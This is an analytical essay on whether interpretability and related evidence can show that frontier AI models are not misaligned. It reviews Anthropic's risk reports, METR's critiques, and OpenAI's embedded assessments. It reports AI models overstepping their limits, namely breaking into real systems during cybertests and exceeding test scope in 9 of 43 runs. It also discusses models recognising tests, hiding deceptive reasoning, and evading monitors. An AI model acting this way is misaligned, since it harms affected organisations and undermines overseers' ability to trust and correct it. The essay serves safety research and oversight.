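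The most encouraging result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reports five studies of a maze task with 731 people in total. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze. A circuit diagram doesn't make checking easier for most readers, since even a specialist with access to the model may need hours to follow one.

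None of these experiments used a finding about a circuit or a feature, and it isn't clear that any experiment has. The closest parallel may be a psychology study, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), in which people read good and bad explanations of human behavior, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain. The brain sentence made the bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. A sentence about "deception features" could have the same effect on a regulator, though this is a guess.

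Expertise in safety review may not stop reviewers from overestimating how well they understand a system. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns about the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He argues that reviewers can mistake a document's coherence or fluency for a real understanding of the system. His evidence comes from psychology and from studies of programmers who use AI, so how often this happens in safety reviews is unknown. He proposes that people involved in a safety decision set out what they understand, so that others can challenge it.

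### Internal evidence in Anthropic's safety documents

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the experiment in which subtracting a "this is a test" direction made the model misbehave more often. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists an Anthropic audit that examined Claude's activations among the few pieces of interpretability work that led to a specific action and showed that the action was useful.

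The Sonnet experiment weakened the safety case because its internal evidence gave a reason to put less trust in behavioral tests that had come out clean. A reader can accept that warning even if the model has ways of recognizing a test other than the direction. If the misbehavior rate had stayed at 0, the developer would have wanted to cite the result as reassurance, and a second, undiscovered way of recognizing tests could have seriously undermined it.

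Anthropic also publishes longer documents in which it argues for an overall level of risk. The first, a practice run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low" by August 2026, when its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared. The *Risk Report* divides its argument into eight numbered claims, most with a stated level of confidence. Five of the eight sort misalignment by whether Anthropic knows about it and how widely it affects a model's behavior.

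| Kind of misalignment | How much there is to worry about | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The last row has the weakest safeguards, so the argument there depends most on the misalignment not existing. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it doesn't:

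- Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely".
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it "somewhat unlikely".
- It is also "somewhat unlikely" that the training these particular models received produced it.
- The models' alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

None of the eight claims is about a mechanism inside the model. Internal evidence can enter through the alignment assessment, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, but that is one of four supports for the safety conclusion, which would probably hold without it. This limits the damage a mistaken interpretability finding could do, but it also means readers shouldn't take "low" as a conclusion drawn from looking inside the model.

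"Very unlikely" is stronger than the report's wording for any of the four reasons individually. This is justified if the reasons are independent enough to reinforce one another. But several of them depend on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate them. If that claim were false, the clean record of earlier models and the clean alignment assessment would both be much weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

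### Two searches through transcripts

Anthropic's investigations of real incidents show how hard it is to establish that something didn't happen, even when the evidence is ordinary text. During cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, a configuration mistake connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers, the company found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

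The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The second search is much better evidence of absence than the first, largely because the investigators knew what trace to look for. A model that broke into a real company's server would almost certainly leave an address somewhere in the log. The conclusion still depends on whether the first pass flagged the right 2 percent and whether Claude read them correctly. Nobody has a comparable list of traces that every deceptive mechanism must leave in a model's activations.

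A separate incident involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. A rate of about one in five is easy to notice, but if the true rate had been 2 percent, there would have been about a 42 percent chance of seeing no violations in 43 runs.

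These searches cover what the models wrote and did. Interpretability is more useful for the next step, explaining why a model acted as it did. But even a well-tested explanation, such as "it believed the servers were part of the simulation", wouldn't establish that the model has no other reason to break into a server.

### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

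They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, whatever their aims. If developers can no longer say that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, they will need evidence that it wouldn't cause one or that safeguards would stop it. Interpretability is a natural candidate for showing that a model wouldn't cause one, so the reviewers' doubts about the existing evidence matter more than their agreement about the rating.

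Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had earlier reached a similarly split verdict on a different section of Anthropic's February report, about the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence inadequate to show it, and would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence. The report relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found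 it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Three agreements on the overall conclusion don't show that Anthropic's risk ratings are well calibrated. A year without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome whether the annual chance is 0.1 percent or 5 percent, so the record will be little help in determining which figure was right. Outsiders can learn more from the narrower claims that support the ratings, such as how often monitoring catches a planted violation, because those can fail often enough for the failures to be counted.

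### What outside assessors can publish

An outside assessor with good access can check evidence that the public can't see. Readers then have to trust the assessor, and they can follow only as much of the reasoning as its agreement with the developer allows it to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed.

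OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The detailed terms differ, but all four groups can publish their findings, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It will assess four claims:

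1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims are that something hasn't happened, and they are only as strong as the fourth. If a model could plan without leaving readable reasoning, clean results on the others would mean much less. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

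Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab takes no payment and controls its report, but that OpenAI decides what access it gets. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the company's most capable models, and Anthropic's risk report treats internal use as the more likely route to a catastrophe. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report, so people outside the research team will see the unpublished results.

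METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. This matters because a developer who chose the samples could steer an assessor away from problems without editing the report.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assignment is mainly interpretability, and its assignment is also the least designed to assure the public. Its researchers will analyze model internals to monitor and debug training, primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some findings along the way, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping to fix a model can be valuable safety work, but the people who do it aren't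 necessarily the right ones to certify the model.

Critics objected mostly to the evaluators' limited access. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

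Conversations with employees may be more important for interpretability than they seem. A published feature comes with a label and perhaps a few examples, but the person who found it also knows how many other features the team tried, which ones failed on new data, and whether the ablation worked the first time.

### How much weight interpretability can bear

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the hopeful case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the aim to a brain scan for AI and set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal is to detect problems, and "most" allows for some to be missed. This goal may also be closer to Anthropic's present priorities than full understanding is.

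In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system, and that there may be no explanation of it that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. Weather forecasters, for example, do better by not following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying broad patterns in a model's representations instead of individual neurons and circuits. Their argument is strongest against a safety case that requires a complete account of the model's mechanism. It has little force against using a probe to catch harmful requests, which is close to what they recommend.

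In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda doubted that any current approach, whether it studies a model's internals or its behavior, would let a developer conclude with high reliability that the model isn't deceptive. He still wanted interpretability to be one of the safeguards because it can add to other evidence and may catch what other checks miss.

How much interpretability adds to other checks depends on whether it fails for the same reasons they do. If a behavioral test and an internal test each miss 20 percent of deceptive models, together they miss 4 percent when their misses are independent, but still 20 percent when the same models defeat both. A model that recognizes tests could pass a behavioral evaluation and also write innocent-looking reasoning, so those two checks share a weakness. The Sonnet experiment suggests that internal evidence can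 at least partly avoid this weakness, because researchers found and removed an internal signal of being tested that was not visible in the model's good behavior.

Orgad and colleagues argue more boldly that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". They ask whether anyone can credibly say a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Their conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow that interpretability is enough to establish alignment, even combined with other evidence. Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with that paper, warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

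### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Investigators need only one good example to show that a model has a problem. Suppose they find a direction that becomes active when a model hides a failed test from its user, and removing that direction makes the model mention the failure. Even if the direction accounts for only half of such cases, the developer would have learned that the model hides failures and would have somewhere to start fixing the problem.

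The claim that a model never hides failures covers every part of the model that could produce the behavior and every input that could trigger it. Finding that the known direction stays inactive rules out only one way of producing it. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over when the usual name mover heads are removed, and a deceptive mechanism could have a backup too. To rule out deception from internal evidence, researchers would need to show that their account is complete, meaning that nothing outside the parts they examined could produce it. The best-studied circuit in a small language model has failed tests of completeness.

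A completeness claim for safety only needs to limit how much the unexplained parts of a model could affect one dangerous behavior, such as deception. The programs that calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the tiny permutation networks did something similar, though they gave a useful guarantee for fewer than half of those networks. Deception is much harder to define than the right answer to a multiplication problem, so researchers would have to agree on what counts as deception before they could rule it out.

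A search that finds nothing can lower the probability of a problem without proving there is none. How much it lowers the probability depends on how likely the search was to find the problem if it existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is secretly and seriously misaligned. If the checks would catch such a model 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the model could hide well enough that the checks would catch it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 7 percent. A safety report would contain the same sentence in both cases, "We found no evidence of serious misalignment."

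Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting problems in models and asking auditors who don't know what was planted to find them. Anthropic has tested its activation-describing tool this way. But planted problems may be cruder than accidental ones, and auditors may be looking for the kind of problem that researchers know how to plant. A 90 percent detection rate on planted problems is therefore better read as an optimistic estimate of the rate on accidental ones. Reporting it would still be much better than saying only that nobody found anything.

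Some safety claims hold regardless of a model's goals or internal workings. For example, a model with no internet connection can't break into an outside server. Anthropic's testers believed they had this assurance, but a configuration error meant they didn't. Still, an engineer can check a network connection in minutes, whereas no one can yet verify that a model isn't deceptive.

### Proposals for safety cases and regulators

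A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators and others have long treated a good safety case as a sign that the people who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this inference is becoming unreliable, because developers work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anybody having understood them. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment argument. The review may have caught mistakes, but it can't show that a person understood the argument.

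They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding in two documents. The first justifies the account of the system itself, including the simplifications in it. They borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that isn't strictly true but is true enough for the purpose. The 26-head circuit is a good example because it is true enough to predict which name GPT-2 Small will usually choose, but not to explain the sentences it gets wrong. Anyone using such a circuit in a safety case would have to specify which of these purposes it was meant to serve.

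The second document is a personal statement by a decision-maker that they understand enough to make the decision. They support it by showing that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. An executive who planned to rely on a deception probe might have to predict how it would respond to a lie told in another language, or name a result that would make them stop trusting it.

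Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code. They were able to apply it, and doing so led them to improve the safety argument and the system's design. But they played the roles themselves, and nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding. It is not yet known whether an executive who passed would make better decisions than one who failed. A company could also coach people to pass the test.

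The proposals for regulators are less developed. Orgad and colleagues observe that policymakers rely on summaries of a whole system, and want researchers to say who could act on a finding, what that person could do and where the finding applies. At its simplest, a researcher would replace "we identified features related to deception" with "this detector caught 80 of 100 planted lies in customer-service chats, and we haven't tried it elsewhere". A regulator could compare that detection rate with a required standard.

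No such standard exists yet, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies rarely make claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Anthropic's eight claims are more structured than Cotra's description suggests, but "somewhat unlikely" is still hard to refute. Her worry also applies to interpretability, because when an auditor confirms that a developer ran a probe as described, the public may think the auditor confirmed that the model was safe.

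Companies that build products on these models face the same difficulty as regulators but have less power to demand answers. The robotics company in the trial needed a safety case for the underlying model before it could finish its own. Barrett and colleagues note that the developers of the most advanced models don't currently give customers such safety cases.
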